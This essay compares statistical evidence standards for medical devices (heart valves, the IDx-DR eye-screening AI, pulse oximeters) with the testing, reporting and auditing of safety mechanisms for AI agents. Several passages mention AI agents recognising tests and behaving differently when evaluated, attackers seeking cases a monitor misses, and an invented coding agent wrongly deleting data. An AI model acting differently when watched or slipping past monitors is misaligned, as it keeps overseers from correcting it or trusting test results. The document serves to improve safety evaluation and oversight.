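The FDA took its reference rates from data on more than 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years, where a valve-year is one valve in one patient for one year. For each type of complication, a new valve's rate had to be significantly below twice the reference rate. The statistics don't require a factor of two, and the researchers who first suggested it called their criteria "arbitrary".

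The required sample size follows from the reference rate *r*. A valve with a true rate of 2*r* should have at most a 5% chance of passing, and a valve with a true rate of *r* should have an 80% chance. Since the variance of a count of rare events is about equal to its average, the number of valve-years needed is approximately

*T* = (1.645 × √(2*r*) + 0.84 × √*r*)² / *r*² ≈ 10/*r*

With a reference rate of 1.2% a year, this gives about 840 valve-years, close to the FDA's requirement of 800. An exact calculation shows that 800 is a rounded figure. Over 800 valve-years, a valve at the 2.4% limit would cause 19.2 complications on average, and one at the reference rate would cause 9.6. If a valve passes with 12 complications or fewer, the valve at the limit passes 5.6% of the time and the one at the reference rate passes 83% of the time. If the maximum is 11, these figures drop to 3.2% and 74%.

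A study of 125 valve-years without a single complication would also be enough to rule out a rate of 2.4%. But a valve with the reference rate would have no complications in 125 valve-years only 22% of the time. Most of the 800 valve-years are needed to make it less likely that an acceptable valve is rejected by chance.

The same problem returns with shorter studies. Valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel had no established reference rates, so *Sample Size Requirements for Clinical Trials of Transcatheter Valve Replacement* recommends following at least 150 patients for a year and collecting at least 400 patient-years of data in total. If regulators applied the 1.2% reference rate to a study of that size, a valve with a true rate of exactly 1.2% would pass only about 48% of the time.

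Counting in valve-years also assumes that the risk stays constant after the first month. Following 800 patients for one year counts the same as following 100 patients for eight years, but only the longer study could show that a valve wears out in its sixth year. Similarly, a million short runs of an AI agent may provide no evidence about failures that appear only after days of continuous work.

A revision of the international standard for valves, begun in 2012, lowered the reference rates and kept the 800 valve-years but dropped the significance test. The observed rate now only has to be below twice the reference rate. A valve whose true rate is exactly at the limit therefore passes about half the time, instead of about 5%. The lower reference rates partly offset this leniency.

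Grunkemeier considers the original method a success. By 2023, only one approved valve had left the market because of complications after surgery. The FDA had approved that valve as a modification of an earlier one, so it never had to pass the test, and a later analysis found that it would have failed. One valve is weak evidence, but the case shows how a product can avoid a good test if regulators treat it as a minor update.

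### An AI system that diagnoses eye disease

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices and could fully analyse the results for 819.

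The trial had separate goals for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

| | Rate to rule out | Rate assumed in planning | People needed | People analysed | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 149 | 198 | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 682 | 621 | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

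If *p*₀ is the rate to rule out and *p*₁ is the rate assumed in planning, the number of people needed is

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The formula gives exactly 149 people for sensitivity, with *z*₁ at 1.96 and *z*₂ at 1.04 for 85% power. The 682 people for specificity correspond to 90% power. Specificity needs far more people mainly because the gap between the two rates is only 5 points, compared with 10 for sensitivity.

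The trial was designed to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and it did. The paper's summary presents the system as having exceeded goals of 85% and 82.5%, but those were the rates assumed in planning. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. If the true sensitivity were 84%, a trial of this size would produce a result at least this good about one time in nine.

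Several features of the trial would also suit a test of an AI agent. An outside company held the results and locked the system so that the developer could not change it during the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues also checked how much missing data could matter by assuming that the system had been wrong about all forty people who lacked a complete expert grading. Sensitivity dropped to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, which still excluded 75%. A team testing a coding agent could make the same assumption about runs that crash or that its judge can't grade.

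The main result leaves out 33 people whose photographs the system could not read. Ten of them had the disease, and counting them as missed cases would reduce the observed sensitivity from 87% to 83%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) also found lower accuracy in routine use when it included unreadable and missing images.

The trial provides much less evidence about the most dangerous cases. The system flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, but the 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is 17%.

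The system also performed worse in the clinic than an almost identical system had in the laboratory, where sensitivity was 97%. It missed about four times as large a share of cases in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute this partly to a stricter reference test and partly to the photographs being taken by clinic staff with only four hours of training. The performance of a safety mechanism for AI agents could drop as much when it moves from a developer's test environment to ordinary users' computers.

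The FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, through the De Novo route in April 2018, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. That review also notes that most studies of AI in eye screening measure diagnostic accuracy instead of patient outcomes. The IDx-DR trial showed that the system detects the disease, but did not show how many people keep their sight because of it.

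### A year of treatment for 100 patients

Regulators have a similar rule for drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. An international guideline, published in the United States as FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), accepts 100 patients treated for at least a year as part of the evidence. If none has a serious adverse reaction, this gives "reasonable assurance" that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year, which is the rule of three (3/*n*) with *n* = 100.

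The limit is loose for a drug that a million people may take, because 3% of them is 30,000 people. The guideline also expects about 1,500 patients in total, including 300 to 600 treated for six months, because most adverse reactions first appear within the first few months. If none of the 1,500 patients has a serious reaction, the upper bound on the rate is 0.2%.

Even so, regulators do not expect these trials to describe reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A reaction that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once among 1,500 people, but a single case may not be enough to tell whether the drug caused it. Regulators leave much of the study of rare reactions to surveillance after approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required such surveillance.

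Under the guideline, a drug should have more safety evidence when its benefit is small, when only a few of the people who take it will benefit, or when the benefit has been shown only on a surrogate measure. The same applies when animal studies or similar drugs suggest a particular danger. By the same reasoning, if two AI agents could cause the same harm, one that saves its users a few minutes should need better safety evidence than one that does something valuable that nobody could do otherwise.

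### A monitor adopted without proof that it saves lives

Pulse oximeters are probably medicine's closest equivalent to a monitor for AI agents. A clip on the patient's finger measures oxygen in the blood, and an alarm warns the anaesthetist if the level drops. The device can't correct the problem itself, so it helps only if someone responds in time.

The largest trial, by the anaesthetist Jakob Moller and colleagues, randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to monitoring with or without an oximeter. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), the Cochrane medical research network's review of the randomised evidence, reports the results.

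| Outcome | With oximeter (10,312 patients) | Without (10,490 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen detected | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| At least one complication after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Death in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Death possibly related to anaesthesia | 3 patients | 4 patients |

Staff without an oximeter had to rely on blood tests and on signs such as the patient's colour, so they missed most cases of low oxygen. This made oximeters seem to cause low oxygen. A smaller trial avoided this problem by attaching oximeters to everyone and hiding the control group's readings from staff. In the recovery room, low oxygen was 1.5 to 3 times less common when staff could see the readings. An AI company can avoid the same problem by running its monitor silently in the control group.

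Oximeters clearly improved the measure closest to what they detect, but complications did not fall. If patients are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in complications runs from about 0.2 percentage points fewer with oximeters to 1.4 points more, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large overall reduction. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that raising slightly low oxygen levels to normal makes little difference to patients, and that the many patients who would have done well anyway may hide a benefit to the few at high risk.

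The trial was far too small to measure whether oximeters prevent deaths caused by anaesthesia. There were three such deaths in one group and four in the other, which is consistent with oximeters preventing nearly 90% of them or more than quadrupling them. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports Moller's explanation that anaesthesia contributed to the deaths of only 0.034% of patients. For heart attacks, which affected 0.15%, Moller estimated that a trial would need 500,000 patients to have 90% power to detect a 25% reduction. To detect the same reduction in anaesthesia-related deaths with the same power, the usual sample-size formula gives about 1.7 million patients. Even detecting a halving of those deaths with 80% power would take about 280,000.

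Hospitals adopted oximeters anyway. The device is painless, it is easy to see how it could prevent deaths, and a patient without oxygen can die within minutes. In a questionnaire, 18% of the anaesthetists in the Danish trial said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80% felt more secure with one.

Those opinions are weak evidence, because an anaesthetist can't know what would have happened without the alarm. Reviews of past accidents have a similar weakness. In one study that Cooper describes, researchers gave experts real cases of injury under anaesthesia but changed whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The experts were much more likely to judge the care inappropriate when they believed the injury was permanent. People who investigate AI incidents may also overestimate how easily a monitor would have prevented the worst ones.

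The argument for oximeters is stronger where anaesthesia is more dangerous. *The impact of pulse oximetry on diagnosis, management and outcomes* describes studies in Papua New Guinea, where hospitals introduced oximeters together with better oxygen supplies. In one study, deaths among young children with pneumonia fell by over a third overall, although they fell in only two of the five hospitals. In a later study of 36 hospitals, pneumonia deaths fell by 59%. The studies compared deaths before and after the change, without a randomised control group, and the oximeters were only one of several improvements.

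Adopting oximeters was reasonable despite the missing proof, because the device does little harm and could prevent a catastrophe. The same evidence would not have justified letting one anaesthetist look after two patients at once because both had oximeters. Likewise, evidence that justifies turning on a monitor that takes few resources to run may not justify giving the AI agent it monitors more authority.

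Over time, people can forget how weak the original evidence was. *Pulse Oximetry*, a 2026 review, states without qualification that oximetry reduces complications and mortality around surgery. Pedersen and colleagues doubt that anyone will run another large trial to test this, since many anaesthetists would refuse to work without an oximeter. AI companies therefore have good reason to run randomised comparisons early, while they are still willing to leave some users without the safety mechanism.

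A monitor can work less well for some people than for others. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin, so a low-oxygen alarm may come too late. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA still had not finalised new guidance on the devices as of October 2026.

### How little testing some AI devices get

The IDx-DR trial is unusually good evidence for a medical AI system. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025 and searched for related trials.

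| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies were observational and had small, uniform groups of patients. Lunde blames this on financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and the reliance on similarity to earlier devices.

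Manufacturers may have tested the other 1,323 devices in studies on stored images or in trials that they never registered, and software that measures the size of an organ may not need a trial with deaths as the outcome. But doctors and patients need to be able to find the evidence to assess it. FDA clearance also influences other countries, and Lunde warns that poorer countries may introduce these devices without checking that they work there.

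The FDA has proposed a partial remedy in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025. The draft includes an example of a public device summary with a model card, which briefly describes an AI model and its performance. The guidance is not yet in effect, and according to Taylor, the agency plans to finalise it in its 2027 fiscal year.

Regulators also rely on finding some problems after a device is on sale. The U.S. Code requires the FDA, when it reviews a device's effectiveness for premarket approval, to consider whether controls after approval could reduce the data needed beforehand. This can get a useful device to patients sooner, but it relies on someone noticing failures and connecting them to the device. That is harder when software misses a disease than when a valve breaks, because a patient whose cancer an AI system overlooked may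 never learn that the cancer was visible on the scan.

### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful practice to copy is setting the performance goal in advance, because a team that chooses its goal afterwards can always choose one it has met. In the invented example, the team's 200 clean runs gave an upper bound of 1.49% on the rate of wrongful deletions, which would meet a goal of 2% but miss a goal of 1%.

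AI developers would find it harder to copy how the FDA chose its goal for heart valves, because no reference rate exists for how often coding agents wrongly delete data. The FDA could set a reference rate for valves because surgeons had published complication rates for years using similar definitions. AI companies could produce the same kind of data if they agreed on what counts as a wrongful deletion and published their numbers of failures and runs. If those data showed that comparable agents wrongly delete data in 1 of every 1,000 runs, the formula for valves would require about 10,000 runs to show that a new agent's rate is below 2 in 1,000.

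The practice of approving a device for a defined population can also apply to AI agents. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. An equivalent limit for a coding agent would name the tasks, tools and permissions that the test covered. It could exclude production databases until someone had tested the agent on one.

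Regulators also require device manufacturers to report possible harms, and some new AI laws already include reporting duties. An American manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. These reports can reveal a kind of failure that the trials missed.

A major difference from IDx-DR is that attackers look for the cases an AI agent's monitor misses. The sensitivity of IDx-DR measured in one year should still be roughly right the next, if the patients and cameras are similar, because retinas don't adapt to the test. A monitor's sensitivity also depends on the attackers, so a performance goal for it has to specify their skill and number of attempts.

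An AI agent, unlike a heart valve, may also change its behaviour because it is being tested. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who know that they are receiving a new drug may report feeling better. Researchers therefore give the control group a placebo and don't tell anyone who received what. Testers can't blind an agent so easily, because it may recognise from the task that it is being tested.

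An AI company may replace its model every few months, while some of the heart patients in Grunkemeier's database had been followed for more than 40 years. The FDA reviews some changes to AI devices in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe its planned modifications and how it will test them, then make them without a new application each time. This suits a scanner that gets more training images of the same kind, but it's less suitable for an agent whose next model may behave differently in ways nobody planned.

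Evidence from earlier versions is also easier to reuse for many devices than for language models, whose past results are a less reliable prior after retraining. In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian device trials, the FDA notes that a device's effect is usually physical and local, so results from the previous version can help predict those of a slightly modified one.

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate AI agents in medicine. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on devices that use generative AI, which it said may bring risks that other medical software does not (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper includes 26 questions, some of them about agents, and is not guidance. One proposal would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports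 this approach in principle in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Another proposal would test a device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

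AI developers should be able to test safety mechanisms much more thoroughly than medical researchers can test devices. Regulators accept a year of data from 100 patients partly because patients are hard to recruit and every trial exposes people to risk. A simulated run of a coding agent puts nobody in danger, and at ten minutes a run, 100 machines can complete 10,000 runs in about 17 hours. Testers can also run the same tasks with and without the safety mechanism, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient without the oximeter.

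Making those runs as varied as patients is difficult. The 819 people in the IDx-DR analysis all had different eyes, and ten practices photographed them. Ten thousand runs of the same few tasks would be a far narrower test. AI developers therefore can't use the small samples in medicine to justify testing little, but they need to spend much of the money they save on writing more realistic tasks.

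## Reporting practice and the rules for AI developers

Abràmoff and colleagues published enough about the IDx-DR trial, including its goals, its counts and the number of people without complete results, for anyone to check its main conclusion. Reports on AI systems rarely include as much detail. New laws and agreements require developers to disclose more about safety, but mostly let them decide how much testing is enough.

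### What published reports leave out

The largest survey of reporting practice covers benchmarks for language models, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a keyword search and a screening model to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

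Only 16% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the others, a two-point difference between two models' scores may be due to chance.

The 16% is uncertain because the experts didn't always agree. Two of them separately reviewed each of 46 articles, and their average agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.52 means the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. On the question about statistics, if reviewers wrongly answered "yes" for 5% of the articles where the answer was "no", and "no" for 5% of those where it was "yes", the true share would be about 12%.

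The survey also found that only 17.1% of benchmarks included any tasks drawn at random from a defined set. If an agent completes 300 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, the 1% upper bound on its failure rate applies to the whole set. If a developer picks the tasks by hand, the bound applies only to similar tasks, and nobody can say exactly which tasks qualify.

Most of these benchmarks measured abilities. Only 8.1% dealt with alignment, and the survey ends in 2024, so it is indirect evidence about how developers report on safety mechanisms now.

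*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examines alignment papers directly, but only ten of them. Navaie judged these papers alone, as a pilot for a preregistered study in which two people will judge each of at least 30 papers.

| What the paper includes | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60% to 98% |
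| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Adequate transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 | 0% to 28% |

Navaie considers the last row the most informative because, even at the top of the interval, most alignment papers lack independent verification. That is a reasonable use of a small sample, but a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, since other researchers usually replicate a study after it appears. The result is better evidence of a lack of outside audits and red-team tests, which researchers could arrange before they publish.

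A paper could earn the high score for discussing uncertainty with a substantial section on limitations, even if it didn't quantify the remaining risk. In a separate audit of eight papers, Navaie found almost no quantified statements of that risk. Researchers often write that their sample was small, but they rarely calculate how high the failure rate could still be given that sample.

Developers' documents have the same weakness. Kaur reviewed nine of them and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, presumably the 4 of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card. None of the nine explained how strongly the trials depended on one another. The review is preliminary, and Kaur doesn't say how many results the documents contained, so we can't calculate what share gave both numbers.

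Some system cards publish useful counts. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the numbers of failures and runs in its agentic misalignment tests, and the card for Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the number of core scenarios behind those tests.

Even complete reports can be hard to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban found no common safety protocol across the ten leading models they examined. Developers allowed attackers different numbers of attempts and used different judges, so a lower failure rate could reflect an easier test.

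### What a sound report contains

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each kind of harm and each model. It starts with the harm, the test procedure, the trial unit, and exact counts of trials and failures. If testers sampled several responses to each prompt, they also report how many, and how similar the results were. They give one upper bound on the failure rate based on the raw counts and another that allows for clustering.

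Other reporting fields show how demanding the test was. Testers state the smallest reduction they planned to detect, and the cost and prior odds behind their standard of evidence. They also report how often their attacks succeed against a model known to be vulnerable. In the last field, they say whether the failure is probably too rare for any affordable test to certify. If it is, Kaur wants them to name the other evidence they rely on.

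Kaur says that developers already have all the data the template needs. They do have the counts, but probably not everything else. A developer would have to run more tests if it had never tried its attacks on a vulnerable model or had never tested the new model on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

The template is meant for tests that find no failures, so it leaves out several things that a report on a safety mechanism needs: the severity of failures, the effect on useful work, the grader's error rate, and earlier versions of the mechanism. It also omits the scoring rule, although Kaur stresses that the failure rate depends on it. Bean and colleagues cover some of these omissions in their checklist, where they ask researchers to define precisely what they measure, say what they leave out, and check any automated scoring for errors.

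Developers can preregister a test by publicly recording, before it starts, what will count as a failure and how many runs they will do. Suppose a team plans to count every wrongful deletion, sees three, and then decides that deleting temporary files doesn't count. The new definition may be sensible, but readers should know that the team chose it after seeing the results.

Readers should also know how many versions the team tried. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, a useless mechanism has up to a 2.5% chance of appearing to reduce failures. If a team tests ten useless mechanisms separately, the chance that at least one appears to work is up to 22%. If the team reports only that one, readers can't tell it from a real success. Navaie therefore asks researchers to report null and negative results alongside successes.

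A report that covers all this can still be short. For the team with the coding agent, it might read as follows, with invented details:

> Before testing, the team published its plan and defined a failure as any deletion the user had not requested. It drew 400 tasks at random from users' past requests and ran each once, half with the approval step and half without. Two people read every transcript. The agent wrongly deleted data in 6 of 200 runs without the step and 0 of 200 with it (p = 0.03), a reduction of 3 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 6.4). The upper bound on the failure rate with the step is 1.5%. Users could have restored the files in all six cases. The agent completed 150 of 200 tasks without the step and 146 of 200 with it, so the test can't rule out that the step lowers the completion rate by 10 percentage points. In 100 further runs on tasks that another group wrote, the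 agent with the step had no failures, for an upper bound of 3%. The team had tried two earlier versions of the step, with 4 and 3 wrongful deletions in 200 runs each.

This shows that the approval step probably helps, but that the evidence is too weak to rely on it for the production database. Readers couldn't tell that from "The approval step eliminated wrongful deletions in testing", which describes the same results.

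Navaie's proposal lets researchers withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details if they list what they withheld, justify it, and explain how reviewers can get access. A developer may have good reason to keep a successful attack secret, but that reason seldom applies to the number of attacks it tried.

### State laws and the Illinois audit

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of the most capable AI models. None of these laws appears to set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials.

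California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and the effectiveness of its precautions. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, developers describe their own policy on third-party assessment, and neither law requires an audit. Another law firm, Akerman, points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

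Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls ensure compliance. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", state whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain each deviation.

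A developer could pass such an audit with very little evidence that its safety mechanisms work. Suppose its framework requires 200 test runs of an approval step and permits release if none ends in a wrongful deletion. The auditor confirms that the developer did the 200 runs and saw no failures, and reports full compliance. The failure rate could still be as high as 1.49%. If the framework had required 3,000 runs and none had failed, the upper bound would be 0.1%. The law may even discourage developers from committing to more runs, because a more ambitious framework gives the auditor more deviations to find.

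Auditors might interpret their task more broadly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations, which could include checking whether 200 runs are enough to show that a mitigation works. How far the audits go will depend largely on which standards auditors consider "generally accepted", since AI safety testing has few.

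Illinois also requires developers to publish a report, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, before they release a new model. Cooley (2026) notes that existing system cards may satisfy many of these requirements. Reusing them avoids duplicate paperwork, but the state could then accept the kind of incomplete result that Kaur found, unless it also asks for the number of trials and failures.

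The law also covers some risks before release. Every three months, developers generally have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. This requirement is sensible because the 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened during internal testing. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Congress may go further. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), includes a section on independent verification. According to DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that carry out audits. A licensing body could set minimum standards of evidence, which individual auditors have little reason to impose on paying clients.

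Navaie argues that the EU AI Act and standards from the international body ISO and the American agency NIST also deal more with how companies organise their work than with worst-case testing in individual experiments, and that they don't enforce reproducibility or adequate statistical power in early research. Navaie compares the proposed principles for researchers with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a NIST framework and an ISO standard, and presents the principles as an addition to all three.

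### The White House accord and AIUC-1

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee oversees the results.

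Under the accord, outside auditors decide whether a company's controls work. This is a better test than the one in Illinois, where auditors check only whether the company followed its plan. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The deadlines the companies agreed on in December give them until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline to finish. The January standards would be a good place to set numerical goals, such as a maximum rate of missed attacks under a specified test. If each company writes its own standards, though, the company that sets the lowest ones will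 find it easiest to comply.

The accord also doesn't define what counts as a working control. One auditor could pass Anthropic's classifier because it did far better than human approval, and another could fail it because it let 11% of dangerous commands through.

Companies can also seek certification for a particular agent. AIUC-1 is a certification from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. In October, the company announced a joint service with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The service combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls. It includes technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*.

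Quarterly retesting makes it harder for an unsafe agent to pass by luck. Suppose each test consists of 500 independent runs on fresh tasks, and the agent fails once in 1,000 runs on average. It has a 61% chance of passing one test without a failure but a 14% chance of passing four in a row. If the agent doesn't change and passes all four, the 2,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.15% on its failure rate, compared with 0.6% for a single test.

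These benefits shrink if the tests reuse the same tasks, since the developer may have fixed only the failures it expects to see again. They also change if the developer updates the model, because the four tests then measure up to four different agents, each with a bound of 0.6%. Retests can still catch a bad update, but an agent that changes the day after a test may run for almost three months before the next one.

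### Fixed thresholds and safety cases

A regulator can turn a vague requirement into a number, as the performance goals for heart valves show. Some AI developers instead use safety cases, which are structured arguments like those supporting Waymo's software releases. OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026.

For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to work on the production database. The team could divide this into four smaller claims:

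- The agent attempts a wrongful deletion in at most 1% of runs.
- The approval step stops at least 90% of those attempts.
- The test tasks resemble the work the agent will do.
- The team can restore any data that the agent deletes.

If the first three claims are true, at most 1 run in 1,000 ends in a wrongful deletion. If the fourth is also true, the damage from those deletions is limited. Test runs can support the first two claims and records of real work can support the third, but the team has to practise restoring a backup to support the fourth.

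Writing the argument down lets a reviewer look for its weakest part. It can also show that the whole argument is less certain than each of its claims, which someone reading the claims one at a time might easily miss. If the team gives each of the four claims a 95% probability, the probability that all of them are true could be as low as 80%.

A safety case can include kinds of evidence that no single statistical test could combine, such as test results, engineering analysis and expert judgement. Kaur suggests that a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than all its evidence together could support. However, Kaur has not worked out how to add up the different kinds of evidence, and is not confident that the idea would work for real safety cases.

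Navaie thinks a fixed numerical threshold makes little sense for alignment. Aviation can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because engineers have data on past failures, can define the ways an aircraft might fail, and know that the aircraft will behave much the same next year. AI developers have none of these advantages when they try to rule out a catastrophe that has never happened. Capable models can also receive an effectively unlimited variety of inputs, so no set of tests can cover them all. Navaie wants stronger evidence for more severe harms, without a specific target.

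This is a good objection to a single threshold for "catastrophe", but it is much weaker for ordinary failures. Developers can define a wrongful deletion and count the many examples that coding agents produce. Kaur's method converts any stated risk tolerance into a minimum number of trials. Unless "proportionate" evidence is defined numerically for failures like these, one developer can call 200 runs proportionate, another can call the same runs inadequate, and nobody can settle the disagreement.

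Case-by-case arguments also give the developer a lot of freedom. The company that wants to release a model usually writes the safety case, chooses its claims and decides which evidence is relevant. If a test result is disappointing, the company can replace that part of the argument. A threshold fixed in advance prevents this, even if its exact value is debatable. The FDA's limit of twice the reference rate for heart valves was arbitrary, but a manufacturer with a poor valve couldn't change it.

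A developer can meet a threshold by choosing easier tasks or a narrower definition of failure, so a requirement of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 runs also has to specify the tasks and what counts as a failure.

A safety case can combine the two approaches, using fixed thresholds for failures that testers can count and argument for the rest, including the claim that the test resembles real use. For the coding agent, a regulator could set the maximum rate of wrongful deletions and leave the team to argue that its backups are adequate. For a failure too rare to test, the safety case should rely on measures such as permission limits rather than on test runs without failures.

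### Auditors who can say no

A favourable audit is strong evidence of safety only if the auditor would probably have objected to an unsafe system. Suppose an auditor approves 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the audit, a favourable report lowers the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to about 10%. If the auditor approved 60% of unsafe systems and still approved 95% of safe ones, the same report would lower that probability only to about 39%.

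The usual worry about audits is that developers choose and pay their auditors. Illinois limits this problem by requiring that the auditor have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and that the fee not depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). But an auditor who reports serious problems may still lose next year's contract.

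The White House accord has no such protections. Desai points out that it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones on price. Auditors have a commercial interest in rules that would create more demand for their services, but their argument is sound, since an auditor who runs fewer tests can charge less and will also find less.

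In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports two critics' objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators who share an office with the staff to befriend them and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

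Auditors still need to be close enough to learn what happened. Chiodo himself says they need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. A company could reduce the risk of capture by rotating the evaluators and having someone outside the company employ them.

Amodei's plan would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The critics distrust this too, since the company would decide which information is sensitive. Illinois gives the public even less, requiring the developer to publish only a high-level summary of each audit within 30 days. If both the reports and the summaries had to include the number of trials, the number of failures and the scope of the tests, it would be much harder to use redactions to hide a weak audit.

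There may also be too few qualified auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market but said that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. One of them should be a statistician, because few reports include the necessary counts. Kaur thinks outside evaluators are most needed to judge whether a test was large and varied enough to support the developer's claim. Existing programmes, including those of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, focus more on whether results hold for new kinds of attack.

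The model may also treat an auditor differently from an ordinary user. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Auditors should therefore run some tests through ordinary accounts, without revealing who they are.

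Regulators could also test the auditors by giving several firms the same agent with a known fault, such as an approval step that fails after fifty prompts, and publishing how many found it. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether an auditor that has passed every client had only safe clients or would pass any client.
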